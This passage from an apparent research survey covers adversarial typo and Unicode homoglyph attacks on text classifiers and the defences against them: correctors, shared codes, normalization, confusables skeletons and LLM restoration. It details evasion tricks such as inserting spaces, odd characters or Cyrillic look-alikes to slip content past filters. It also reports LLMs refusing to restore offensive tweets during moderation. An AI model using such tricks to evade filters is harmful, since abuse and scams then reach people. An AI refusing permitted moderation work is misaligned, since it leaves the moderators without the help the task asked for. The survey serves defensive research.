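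Even with connected components, only 61.9% of inputs had a single reachable encoding. Only vocabulary words are guaranteed to share one code with their typos, but texts also contain rare names and other unknown strings. A correctly spelled name may get the placeholder, then get the code of an ordinary word after one edit. Agglomerative clustering left fewer than nine reachable encodings for most film reviews and RTE inputs, so checking them all was still quick.

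### Scrambled inner letters

The drawback is smaller when the attacker can make fewer kinds of changes. Jones and colleagues also consider an attacker who can only reorder the inner letters of each word. Two words then share a typo only if they have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, so a code made of those three things never changes under this attack. The semi-character spelling corrector uses the same information.

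The attack lowered plain BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. With connected-component codes, accuracy was 81.4% both with and without the attack. Without the attack, the codes lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on film reviews, 8.4 on MNLI and 9.7 on RTE, but did not lower it on MRPC.

Few English words collide under this code. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) alphabetized the inner letters of every word in the British National Corpus. Of about 1.09 million distinct word forms, only 1,372 became identical to another form. Some of these are common, such as "from" and "form", so the 1,372 make up roughly 2.5% of the corpus's text.

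When several words share a code, context usually shows which one was meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid such words in 2.55 million sentences and used BERT to pick the candidate that fitted best. BERT was right 96.6% of the time, but only 39% of the time when the word was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre". The surrounding words were spelled normally, which makes the task easier than reading a fully scrambled text.

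Collisions are therefore probably too rare to explain most of the 4.8-point drop that Jones and colleagues saw with the codes. The encoding also replaces unknown words with a placeholder, even when they are spelled correctly, so the limited vocabulary is a more likely cause, though nobody has tested this.

Sperduti and Moreo also trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text with the inner letters of each word sorted. After 500,000 training steps, the average score on a set of language tasks was 0.675, compared with 0.712 for a model trained on normal text. After two million steps it reached 0.709, but the normal model didn't get the extra training, so this doesn't show that sorting leaves performance unchanged. The sorted-text model remained clearly worse at judging grammar (0.138 against 0.195). When they sorted all the letters, including the first and last, longer training brought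 no improvement, which suggests that this version permanently loses information.

### What ignoring context costs

Robust encodings encode each word separately, so "aet" becomes "at" even in a sentence about helping a criminal, where a reader would see that the writer meant "abet". The classifier reads the whole encoded sentence and can still use the context, but it can't tell which word was meant when both fit.

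An ideal corrector would use context to restore every word, with higher fidelity and no loss of stability. Real correctors make mistakes, and using context makes those mistakes harder to count. If the correction of a word depends on its neighbours, an attacker can change it by misspelling them. The evaluator then can't list each word's possible outputs separately, and checking every combination of typos is infeasible. Jones and colleagues think stable encodings that use context are possible but leave them to future work.

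These codes also suit classifiers better than chatbots. A sentiment classifier may not need to distinguish "abet" from "about" in a review, but a language model needs the exact words to quote a name, edit a program or translate a sentence.

### Vectors that typos barely move

Other researchers keep a separate representation for each string and try to place a typo's vector close to the correct word's. This preserves more distinctions than a shared code, but it no longer allows the exact count, because a slightly different vector is still a different input and may change the answer.

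#### Learning from pairs of spellings

Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, started from FastText, a method that builds a word's vector by adding up vectors for the short letter sequences in it. A misspelling already shares some of these sequences with the correct word. They added a second training objective that pulls the two closer together:

L = (1 − α) × L_context + α × (|T| / |M|) × L_spelling

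L_context is FastText's usual loss, which rewards predicting a word's neighbours in ordinary text. L_spelling rewards predicting the correct word from the letter sequences of its misspelling and penalizes similarity to random other words. |T| is the number of words in the text and |M| is the number of misspelling pairs. Their ratio keeps the larger dataset from dominating, and α sets the weight of L_spelling.

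The 20 million pairs came from a program that imitated the errors people had corrected in their own search queries. Edizel and colleagues then used the vectors to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100:

| Labeler trained on | Vectors | Every test word misspelled | Clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with 10% misspelled words | FastText | 65.7 | 94.1 |
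| Text with 10% misspelled words | New vectors, α = 0.05 | 68.9 | 93.9 |
| Clean text | FastText | 30.5 | 94.3 |
| Clean text | New vectors, α = 0.05 | 28.5 | 94.3 |
| Clean text | New vectors, α = 0.99 | 32.6 | 90.9 |

The new vectors helped a labeler trained on text with misspellings. They did little for one trained only on clean text, unless α was so high that accuracy on clean text fell. In this experiment, adding some typos to the labeler's training text mattered much more than the choice of vectors.

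*RETVec* (2023) also trains on pairs, and turns each word's characters into a vector of 256 numbers. It reports that text classifiers using this method were about 1% more accurate than those using other methods, and up to 15% more resilient when a fifth of the words contained typos. The component is smaller than a megabyte, so it can run on a phone.

#### Search queries and sentence vectors

Search engines often compare a vector for the query with vectors for the documents, so a typo in a short query can spoil the results. In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues train a model to keep the vector for a misspelled query close to the vector for the correct one (stability) and distinct from those for similar queries (fidelity). Without the second aim, the training could also pull different queries together.

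*Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (2026) tries a version of this with real users' corrections. It trains on pairs of queries in which a user's first query failed and a reworded or respelled one succeeded. This raised the share of searches with the right item among the first ten results by 0.02.

Current sentence vectors are still fragile. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* replaced 10% of characters at random and measured how well nine models' vectors matched human judgments of sentence similarity. This is heavy damage, since about 40% of five-letter words contain at least one wrong character. The models' scores fell to 51 to 63% of their values on clean text. Training on pairs of clean and damaged sentences raised this percentage for BERT from 52% to 59%, but slightly lowered its score on clean text.

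The training pairs in these methods contain typical or random typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead used LEAF to train text encoders on harmful edits, which also made image generation more robust. After two edits to each of five sample captions, the image generator SDXL drew something completely different for two of them. With the robust encoders, all five images resembled the originals, though some details were wrong.

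#### Building the similarity in

A model can also represent similar spellings with similar input vectors without learning to do so from pairs. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) replaces the learned table of token vectors with a fixed rule that computes each vector from the token's characters and their positions, followed by one learned transformation. In a small GPT-2 model, a typo left the most probable next token unchanged in 55.5% of 110 test prompts, compared with 47.3% for the usual table, a difference of nine prompts. The tokenizer stays the same, so a typo can still split a word into different tokens. The rule also gives similar vectors to different words, such as "nation" and "notion" or "compute" and "commute", so later layers have to separate them, which is the fidelity problem again.

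Pixel-based models read an image of the text, so a swapped letter changes only a small part of the input. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model, PIXEL, with BERT after training both on clean text. With realistic typos at a rate of 40%, BERT's input grew by almost 30% because misspelled words split into more tokens, while PIXEL's barely changed in length. BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on film reviews and 23.7% on MNLI, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%.

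PIXEL is weaker than BERT on clean English, though. After training on 20,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PIXEL scored 65.7% and BERT scored 76.8%. PIXEL is also harder to train. Tang and colleagues trained each model ten times at each of six learning rates. BERT learned the task every time, while PIXEL learned it in at most nine of the ten runs at any rate, and in none at the highest and lowest rates. They tested PIXEL only on random typos, not on typos chosen to fool it.

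## What happens when the attacker may edit more freely

Spelling correctors and shared codes both protected BERT well in their designers' tests, which limited where and how the attacker could edit. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed those limits in 2024, both defenses failed completely.

### The five rules

They summarize the limits as five rules:

- **One edit per word:** the attacker may not edit the same word twice.
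- **First letter:** the first letter of each word stays as it is.
- **Last letter:** so does the last letter.
- **Short words:** the attacker may not edit words of fewer than four letters.
- **Lowercase letters only:** edits may involve only lowercase English letters, which rules out spaces, digits, capitals and punctuation.

Under these rules, "charming" can become "chrming" or "charxming", but not "harming", "charmin", "ch4rming" or "ch arming".

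Neither original study used exactly this set. Pruthi and colleagues also protected very common words, allowed only one or two edits per review and limited substitutions to neighbouring keys. Jones and colleagues let the attacker edit any number of words, including short ones, so "the" could become "thae".

Both studies took their rules about first and last letters from the research on reading jumbled words that also inspired the semi-character network. They cite a 1976 doctoral thesis by Graham Rawlinson and a 2003 article by Matt Davis. If people can read words with jumbled inner letters, it is reasonable to expect a model to as well. But it doesn't follow that other edits make a text unreadable, or that attackers will avoid them.

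### What each rule contributes

Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the strongest corrector of Pruthi and colleagues in front of a BERT classifier for film reviews (SST-2). They also trained a BERT classifier on the agglomerative codes of Jones and colleagues. Their attack, Charmer, then searched for harmful edits to each complete system, first with all five rules, then with one rule removed at a time, and finally with none. The accuracies in this table are clean accuracy (88.5% for the corrector and 83.9% for the codes) multiplied by the share of attacks that fail:

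| Rules in force | Attack success, corrector | Accuracy, corrector | Attack success, codes | Accuracy, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 26.3% | 0.96% | 83.1% |
| All but "short words" | 74.6% | 22.5% | 0.96% | 83.1% |
| All but "one edit per word" | 74.1% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 79.4% |
| All but "last letter" | 93.9% | 5.4% | 71.7% | 23.7% |
| All but "first letter" | 98.6% | 1.3% | 88.9% | 9.3% |
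| All but "lowercase letters only" | 99.2% | 0.7% | 98.1% | 1.6% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The codes work almost perfectly when the attacker must follow all five rules. This agrees with the exact calculation by Jones and colleagues, in which typos could change the classification of about 2.9% of the correctly classified reviews. But dropping any one of three rules, those that forbid using other characters, editing first letters, and editing last letters, lets the attacker defeat the codes on most reviews.

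The other two rules matter little. Allowing edits to short words makes no difference to the codes, which already cover typos in those words. Such typos are also easy for people to spot. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), ten people had three seconds to look for typos in each sentence. They noticed typos more often in words that had little effect on the model's predictions, many of them very common words such as "the" and "it". For example, "ut's a charming and often affecting journey" looks strange to a reader but did not change the model's prediction.

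The corrector does badly even with all five rules. Pruthi and colleagues measured 68.0% accuracy under two edits, but Charmer can edit more words and isn't limited to neighbouring keys when it substitutes a letter. One of its edits, which obeys all five rules, changed "astounding" to "antounding", and the corrector turned that into "annoying".

With no rules limiting the attacker's edits, the corrector is worse than no defense. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits per review to defeat the corrected system and 1.47 to defeat BERT alone. Every successful attack takes at least one edit, so with an average of 1.28, a single edit was enough for at least about 72% of the reviews. The corrected system's accuracy under one free edit is therefore at most about 25%, compared with 33% for BERT alone and 69% for BERT trained against Charmer.

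### Why one space is enough

Both front ends handle one word at a time and rely on spaces to separate words. When Charmer replaced the first "a" in "charming" with a space, the corrector received two strings, "ch" and "rming". It outputs one word for each string, so it couldn't rejoin them and produced "cold running". The codes have the same weakness and turned "asto nding", from "astounding", into "also nothing". In both cases the classifier received ordinary words instead of the word of praise, with no sign that anything was missing.

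An attacker can also use unusual characters to remove a chosen word from the classifier's input. Charmer changed "charming" to "æharming", which isn't a permitted typo of any known word, so the classifier received only the placeholder.

Changing a first letter can also produce a string that the codes don't cover, or one that they map to a different word. The corrector has similar trouble because it was trained on typos inside words and relies heavily on the first and last letters.

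The fifth rule, which allows only lowercase letters, also excludes capitals, but this did not affect the result because Charmer used only characters that occur in the dataset, and the SST-2 reviews contain no capitals. Against undefended models, Charmer most often inserted punctuation marks and other special characters, so the rule excludes many of the edits it would otherwise make.

The proof for the shared codes still holds, as does the 80.7% robust accuracy on film reviews, but only within the attack surface of Jones and colleagues, which does not include "ch rming". *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) instead covers all changes within one or two Levenshtein edits, anywhere in the text.

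### Do free edits change the meaning?

A defender can object that the attacker no longer has to preserve the text's meaning. If an edit destroys an important word, the meaning may change, and the classifier may be right to change its answer. According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), attacks that allow any letter or punctuation mark "make no attempt to maintain semantics" and instead keep the change as small as possible.

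Some of Charmer's examples support this objection. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it changed "are not able to be searched" to "are Got able to be searched". A reader may guess that "Got" replaced "not", but without "not" the sentence could mean the opposite.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found clearer cases in 2025 when they attacked an image generator with up to two unrestricted edits per caption. "Bear" became "beer", "stop" became "shop", "bananas" became "bandanas" and "wave" became "pave". The generator drew what the altered captions described, so its images were not errors. The researchers concluded that attacks on image generators need a rule against creating new English words. Their rule accepts an edit only if it reduces the number of English words in the text. They did not apply it when testing classifiers.

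The five rules would not have prevented most of these changes. "Beer", "shop" and "bandanas" each take one edit inside the word, and only "pave" changes a first letter. Even an attack that follows the rules can change a word's meaning. The attack of Pruthi and colleagues, which follows them, changed "likes" to "lies" in "everyone really likes the newest benefits".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attacker can break the rules without changing the meaning of the whole text. The rules are meant to keep every word readable, but a classifier's label depends on the whole sentence. For example, "It's a ch rming and often affecting journey" is still a positive review, even for a reader who can't make out the damaged word.

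#### Evidence from human readers

In the human check by Pruthi and colleagues, people recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 attacked reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones, so the attack made almost no difference to them. With a sample this small, the true rate for attacked reviews could be as low as about 86%.

Replacing whole words seems to damage the meaning more. In a survey of 378 adults, reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants correctly labeled 71.9% of texts altered by word-based attacks and 88.8% of the originals. This is only a rough comparison with the results of Pruthi and colleagues, because the texts and readers differed.

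The check by Pruthi and colleagues covered an attack that followed the rules, so it is not direct evidence about free edits. Other studies suggest that people can read text that breaks the rules. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), six people were good at recovering sentences in which many characters had been replaced by look-alikes. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) collected altered spellings that people had actually written. Human judges found that attacks using these spellings preserved meaning much better than TextBugger did.

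Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared the original and attacked reviews automatically, using the similarity of their sentence vectors. For undefended BERT, the average similarity was 0.90 without the rules and 0.87 with them, probably because an unrestricted attacker needs fewer edits. For the shared codes, it was 0.88 without the rules and 0.92 with them.

Such measures can be misleading for typos. The same study shows this with another measure, perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. "This film is good" scored 137, "This film is bad" scored 237 and "This film is goodd" scored 1,045, so the typo looks far worse than the change that reverses the meaning. A human check of reviews altered without the rules would be better evidence.

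How much an edit may damage a text also depends on who reads it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives the example of people who share an illegal PDF. Its readers know that someone has altered the document and don't mind as long as they can understand it. Readers also accept words misspelled to avoid censorship. Free edits are therefore a realistic threat to a content filter. When a single word can decide the correct answer, as with "not" or "bear", an evaluator should check that the edit hasn't changed that answer before counting the attack as a success.

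### Possible repairs

#### Codes for a wider attack surface

One could rebuild the shared codes to cover edits anywhere in a word. If all letters in a word of n letters are open to one edit (an insertion, deletion, substitution or swap), and no two neighbouring letters are the same, an alphabet of A characters gives

2An + A

variants, including the word itself. "Movie" has 182 variants under the original rule. It has 286 if the first and last letters can change too, and 605 with the 55 characters that Charmer used on SST-2.

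The bigger problem is that many more words would share typos. Under the original rule, two words can share a typo only if they have the same first and last letters. Without the first-letter rule, "god" and "bad" share the typo "bod", and "good" becomes "god" when it loses an "o". If all linked words go in one cluster, "good" and "bad" would then get the same code, which would badly hurt a review classifier. Agglomerative clustering could keep them apart, but an attacker could then switch some words from one code to another.

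*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes the original codes as very stable at the expense of fidelity, and codes that cover more kinds of edits would lose more fidelity. Jones and colleagues rebuilt their codes for scrambled inner letters, but that attack, like the original one, keeps the first and last letters in place. The accuracy of codes built for attacks that can change those letters is unknown.

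Attacks that add or delete spaces are harder to cover because they change the number of words, so the evaluator could no longer work out the possible codes word by word.

#### Cleaning up characters first

A simpler repair is to normalize the text before it reaches the front end, for example by converting capitals to lowercase and deleting symbols inside words. "Ch#rming" would become "chrming", an ordinary typo that the codes cover. However, some symbols matter, as in prices, web addresses and "we're", which would become "were".

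Normalization can't solve the whole problem, because it doesn't undo changes to first letters. Those changes alone let the attack succeed against the codes on 88.9% of reviews. Normalization also can't delete every space, because most of them are supposed to be there. A system would need to recognize that "ch rming" was one word, and an attacker could then look for splits that it joins incorrectly.

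Zhu and colleagues' spell-checker doesn't require the first and last letters to be correct. They also built two alternatives that split suspicious words into different tokens instead of correcting them, one of which uses a separate token for each character. They deployed neither, because both rewrite every word that the detector flags, and the detector's false-repair rate was 22 to 25%. All these methods were tested on random typos, so the results don't show how well they would withstand an attacker who edits freely.

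#### Adversarial training behind the front end

The classifier could also train on the front end's mistakes. The trainer would run Charmer against the whole system, pass the altered reviews through the corrector or the codes, and train the classifier to give the results their original labels. The classifier might then learn to rely less on any single word, such as "nothing". But it can't recover information the front end has removed, so a review with only one word that indicates its label would still be vulnerable.

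This combination remains untested. The models that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained against attacks in 2024 and 2025 read the text directly.

Adversarial training alone also leaves models vulnerable to many attacks. In the 2025 study, it raised a CLIP model's accuracy on film reviews under one free edit from 6.8% to 23.2%, with clean accuracy at about 72%. The model still did worse under attack than random guessing between the two labels.

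## Look-alike and invisible characters

Charmer got past the shared codes partly by using characters they don't cover, such as the "æ" in "æharming". Attackers can draw on thousands more from Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems. Some look exactly like English letters and others are invisible, so an altered text can look the same as the original.

### How two strings can look the same

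Computers store each character as a number called a code point. Latin "a" is U+0061 and Cyrillic "а" is U+0430, though most fonts draw them identically. Unicode offers several ways to disguise a word:

- **Homoglyphs** may come from another alphabet or from the styled letters that Unicode provides for mathematics.
- **Zero-width characters** take up no space on the screen. Some languages need them to control how neighbouring letters join.
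- **Direction marks** control the order in which a program displays characters, because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. With one of these marks, the stored letters "elcric" appear on the screen as "circle".
- **Combining accents** are separate characters that attach to the letter before them. "Ç" can be a single character or a "C" followed by a cedilla.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives several versions of "Circle" that look nearly the same, including these:

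| Version | Code points |
|---|---|
| All Latin | 0043 0069 0072 0063 006C 0065 |
| Three Cyrillic letters | 0421 0069 0072 0441 006C 0435 |
| All Cyrillic | 0421 0456 0433 0441 04C0 0435 |

Ordinary text rarely mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters in one word, so a tokenizer may well have a token for "Circle" but probably has none that mixes the two alphabets. Without such a token, it has to split a version of "Circle" with Cyrillic "С", "с" and "е" wherever the alphabet changes, which gives at least five tokens: "С", "ir", "с", "l" and "е".

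### Standard normalization

Unicode normalization gives equivalent strings the same code points. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms. NFC and NFD determine whether an accented letter is one character or two. NFKC and NFKD also replace variants of a character with the plain version, so the mathematical bold "𝐇" becomes "H" and the single character "ﬁ" becomes "fi".

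No Unicode normalization form deletes zero-width characters or changes Cyrillic "а", which is a separate letter from Latin "a". An attacker who knows that a system uses NFKC can therefore use Cyrillic letters instead of styled ones.

*The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) tested normalization on 700 real tweets with homoglyphs, most of them Cyrillic. It measured how similar the tweets were to versions corrected by hand, where 1 means identical. The score was 0.53 both with NFKD normalization and with no cleaning.

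Some tokenizers clean text, so models differ in which characters they are vulnerable to. Bitton and colleagues tested models on a task where they judge whether one sentence follows from another. Zero-width characters cut RoBERTa's score from 62.1% to 35.5%, close to random guessing among three answers, but left BERT's at 53.8%. Decorative fonts cut BERT's score to 36.4% but barely affected ALBERT's, which went from 63.0% to 62.3%. The likely reason is that BERT's tokenizer deletes invisible characters and ALBERT's converts styled letters to plain ones.

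### The table of look-alikes

Catching a Cyrillic "а" takes a list of which characters look alike. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, called the confusables table, with a procedure for comparing two strings:

1. Put the characters in the order in which a screen would show them.
2. Separate accents from their letters, using NFD.
3. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
4. Use the table to replace each character with its prototype, one character or short string that stands for a group of look-alikes.
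5. Apply NFD again.

The result is the string's skeleton, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. All three versions of "Circle" have the same skeleton. So does "Circ1e", because the table maps the digit 1 to a lowercase "l". A website can compare skeletons to reject a new username such as "аdmin" with a Cyrillic "а".

The skeleton is only for comparison, and the Unicode Consortium warns against using it as a cleaned version of the text. The table maps both capital "I" and the digit "1" to lowercase "l", so "It is 11" would become "lt is ll". A classifier trained on normal English would do worse on such text.

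The table also conflicts with NFKC on 31 characters. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, gives the example of "ſ", an old form of "s". NFKC turns it into "s", but the table turns it into "f" because of its shape, so "teſt" becomes "teft". Running NFKC first avoids all 31 conflicts. Of the table's roughly 1,400 entries that map a single character to a Latin letter or digit, only 605 are still needed after NFKC.

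An attacker can look for characters that the table lacks. For example, paultendo had to add eight entries for small capital letters. The consortium builds the table by comparing characters in common fonts and collecting suggestions from volunteers, and it is still looking for more. It published the previous version of the standard in September 2025 and the current one in August 2026, so a newly noticed look-alike may take about a year to be added. The table's mappings can also change between versions, so systems have to recompute any stored skeletons.

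Cooper and colleagues found that offensive tweets contained new homoglyphs every year from 2009 to 2022. These homoglyphs were new to their collection of tweets, but the table may already have included many of them.

### A rule-based cleaner at Meta

Bitton and colleagues built the Adversarial Text Normalizer, a cleaner that rewrites the text. It replaces look-alikes and decorative letters using its own tables and deletes zero-width characters. If a word contains many punctuation marks and doesn't look like a web address, the normalizer removes the marks and joins the remaining single letters. It also uses a list to restore censored words such as "k!ll".

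They tested it on five hate speech classifiers that had already trained on several rounds of adversarial examples. These are the average scores, out of 100:

| Change to the text | Without the cleaner | With the cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
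| Extra spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The cleaner almost completely reverses changes that have a definite inverse, without lowering the score on ordinary English. On HateCheck, a second test set, zero-width characters cut one classifier's score from 49.5 to 0.6, and the cleaner brought it back to 49.5. Extra spaces are much harder to reverse because most spaces belong in the text.

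It also needs little compute, processing about 77 texts per second on an ordinary server processor. When a new trick appears, an engineer can add a rule for it.

Bitton and colleagues also ran one of the few tests with adaptive attackers. Security specialists at Meta wrote 98 hateful texts designed to evade detection, first with tricks they knew and then with access to the cleaner's code. The cleaner raised the average score on these texts only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the texts used typos or keyboard look-alikes, which the cleaner doesn't handle, and others repeated letters or replaced words with emoji.

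The results combine both halves of the session, so it's unclear how much access to the code helped. But the test does show that the large gains in the table depend on attackers using tricks that the cleaner covers.

### Recognizing characters by their shape

A program can also compare the shapes of characters, which avoids compiling a list by hand. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* did this in 2019 by computing each character's vector from its picture, so that look-alikes get similar vectors. These vectors only work for models that read single characters. Another option is to draw each character and convert it to a plain letter with the kind of character recognition program used for scanned documents.

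Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BitAbuse*, compared such methods on phishing emails. They collected 262,258 emails from a website where people report Bitcoin scams, and extracted 325,580 English sentences. The scammers had altered only 26,591 of these, so the researchers altered the rest automatically. The table shows how many words each method restored correctly:

| Method | Scammers' alterations | Artificial alterations |
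|---|---|---|
| Table of characters with similar pixels | 55.2% | 33.7% |
| Character recognition | 65.3% | 31.8% |
| Spell-checker | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 50.3% |
| Character-level BERT, trained on this task | 99.8% | 95.3% |

Matching characters to letters by shape alone was not enough. The pixel table lacked many of the characters that scammers used, and character recognition was unreliable on accented characters. Both methods also examine one character at a time, so they always map a given character to the same letter, even if it stands for different letters in different words.

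The best method was a version of BERT that reads single characters and predicts each original letter from the letters around it. It still made mistakes, such as restoring "mail" as "mall", especially when several altered characters were next to each other.

The 99.8% probably overstates how well the model would handle a new attacker. When trained on only 1% of the data, it still restored 97.0% of the words scammers had altered, but only 53.2% of the artificially altered ones. Scammers seem to reuse a small set of tricks, mostly replacing vowels. The random split may also have put near copies of the same scam email in both the training and test data. An attacker who wanted to defeat the model could choose characters that other scammers don't use.

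#### Combining shape and context

In *OCR-Assisted Masked BERT for Homoglyph Restoration towards Multiple Phishing Text Downstream Tasks*, Lee, Park and Lee (2025) combined character recognition with a character-level BERT. They rendered thousands of Unicode characters as images, ran a recognition program on them and saved the 13,488 results in a table. The system first replaces characters using this table, and BERT then uses context to correct the resulting text.

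This method restored 95.2% of words in real scam texts before BERT was trained on altered text, and 99.6% afterward. Removing the recognition step lowered accuracy by about 14%. The step is probably most useful when no altered text is available for training, since the BERT model in *BitAbuse* reached 99.8% without it.

The researchers did not measure the added delay. Looking up characters in a saved table is fast, so BERT probably causes most of the delay. The model's output has to be as long as its input, so it is poorly suited to removing inserted characters.

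Because the table is fixed, an attacker with a copy can search it for characters that the recognition program misread but people read correctly. For example, the program read "ß" as "K" and "ð" as "A". BERT may correct some of these errors, but it would have little context in a text full of them. None of the tests used characters chosen this way.

#### Alterations the model has not seen

Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze*, show how much a model's ability to restore altered words depends on its training examples. They altered 7,911 English words in nine ways, including three that use look-alike characters, and trained ByT5, a model that reads bytes, to restore the originals. It restored 78.9% of the visually altered words when trained on the same kinds of alteration, but only 22.3% when trained solely on typos and sound-alike spellings. People restored 63.2%.

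They then used the better version as a front end for Mistral-7B, which rated comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. AUC, the probability that a harmful comment gets a higher rating than a harmless one, fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when half the words contained visual alterations. The front end raised it to 0.77. However, the attack used the same kinds of alteration as the training data.

### Asking a language model to restore the text

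Large language models learn from a lot of unusual text, so they can restore some altered words without special training. Moffett and Dhingra tested how well several models could restore single words with visual alterations. GPT-4 restored 74.5%, more than people did, while GPT-3.5 restored 62.2% and Llama-2-70B 40.3%. These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better.

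Context helps a model restore altered words less than one might expect. When the altered word appeared in the abstract of a scientific paper, Mistral-7B restored 90.4% of the words that it could also restore in isolation, but only 36.0% of the others. An attacker would therefore do best to alter words that are hard to guess from context, such as names.

Cooper and colleagues tried two ways of restoring whole tweets. In the direct method, the model gets a few examples and replaces the non-Latin characters itself. In the indirect method, a program first replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model fills in the blanks. They ran four hate speech detectors on the 700 real tweets after each kind of cleaning. The table gives the average F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

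| Cleaning | Similarity to the tweets corrected by hand | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Unidecode, a transliteration program | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| By hand | 1 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o-mini's direct corrections helped the detectors almost as much as corrections by hand. The indirect method discards the shapes of the homoglyphs, so a word made entirely of them becomes only blanks.

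Cooper and colleagues did not test the confusables table, the strongest alternative that needs little compute, so a language model's advantage over it is unknown. The table would turn the Cyrillic "р" in a disguised "apple" into "p". Unidecode turns it into "r" because it replaces Cyrillic letters with Latin ones that sound similar.

Training the detectors on altered tweets also recovers much of the loss. After this training, their average F1 on uncleaned tweets was 0.83, compared with 0.92 when they were both trained and run on tweets that GPT-4o-mini had corrected directly.

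#### Refusals and censored words

Texts that need moderation are often offensive, and a safety-trained model may refuse to repeat them. With one set of examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 95.1% of the tweets. GPT-4o-mini refused none in the same tests, but it refused about 13% of the texts in *BitAbuse*. Both models sometimes restored a swear word and then censored it with asterisks, which removes the evidence the detector needs.

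An attacker could provoke refusals by adding offensive language. A system that passes on the original text after a refusal would then have no protection. It could instead treat the refusal as a warning sign, but this would also affect people who quote abuse to report it.

Refusals are one reason for GPT-4o mini's low score in the *BitAbuse* comparison. Another is that the measure counts a word as correct only if it is in the right position, so one missing word can make every later word count as wrong. On a measure that ignores word order, GPT-4o mini scored 89.7% on the scammers' alterations and the spell-checker scored 87.3%.

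### Damage to ordinary text

A cleaner that assumes every unusual character is an attack will damage text in which those characters belong:

| Cleaning step | Ordinary text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | 2⁵ | 25 |
| Replacing Cyrillic look-alikes | "сор", Russian for "litter" | "cop" |
| Removing accents | French "péché" (sin) and "pêche" (peach) | "peche" for both |
| Deleting zero-width characters | a Persian word meaning "a letter" | a word meaning "names of" |

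The Persian example comes from the Unicode Consortium, which also shows that some words in Malayalam and Sinhala can't be written correctly without zero-width characters. The Consortium recommends allowing these characters only between letters where they can make a visible difference. This rule keeps them where those languages need them and still removes them from the middle of English words.

The studies of cleaning provide little evidence of how often such damage occurs. Bitton and colleagues tested their cleaner only on English and hope that others will extend it to more languages. The two phishing studies excluded emails in other languages, and Cooper and colleagues instruct the model to replace all non-Latin characters, which would ruin a tweet in Russian or Greek. Cleaning can also remove capitals. The restored sentences printed in *BitAbuse* are all lowercase, which removes a clue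 to which words are names.

Changing only words that mix alphabets can limit the damage. Russian and Greek sentences then stay as they are, while "Сirсlе" with three Cyrillic letters becomes "Circle". But some names mix alphabets on purpose, such as "Toys-Я-Us". NFKC can also create a mixture, because it turns the micro sign in "µm" into a Greek letter.

This rule also misses words written entirely in another alphabet, such as the all-Cyrillic "СігсӀе". About 7% of the altered spellings that Cooper and colleagues collected from real tweets consisted only of homoglyphs. To catch these, a system has to use the surrounding text. In the Unicode Consortium's example, a browser might accept the Cyrillic "сігсӀе" in a web address before the Russian ending ".рф" but warn the user if it comes before ".com". Similarly, a cleaner could replace a Cyrillic word that looks Latin only if the rest of the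 sentence is in English, but it would sometimes change a genuine Russian word quoted in an English sentence.

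## Reading bytes or randomly split tokens

A typo changes a word's letters and usually also how the tokenizer splits the word into tokens. Spelling correctors and character cleaners repair the letters. Other defenses leave the letters unchanged and make the model less dependent on the split, either by having it read single bytes or by training it on many different splits of the same text.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* suggests why it matters how words are split into tokens. Dropping whole words degraded models with very different designs at nearly the same rate, while changing single characters affected them very differently. The study attributes this to the tokenizer, because splitting a misspelled word into different tokens disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping the word.

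For any given string, a tokenizer normally returns one fixed sequence of tokens, the canonical tokenization. The vocabulary usually allows others. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution", with a vocabulary that contains the whole word, some fragments and every single letter:

| Tokenization | Tokens | Number of tokens |
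|---|---|---|
| Canonical | revolution | 1 |
| Alternative | re, v, ol, ution | 4 |
| Single letters | r, e, v, o, l, u, t, i, o, n | 10 |

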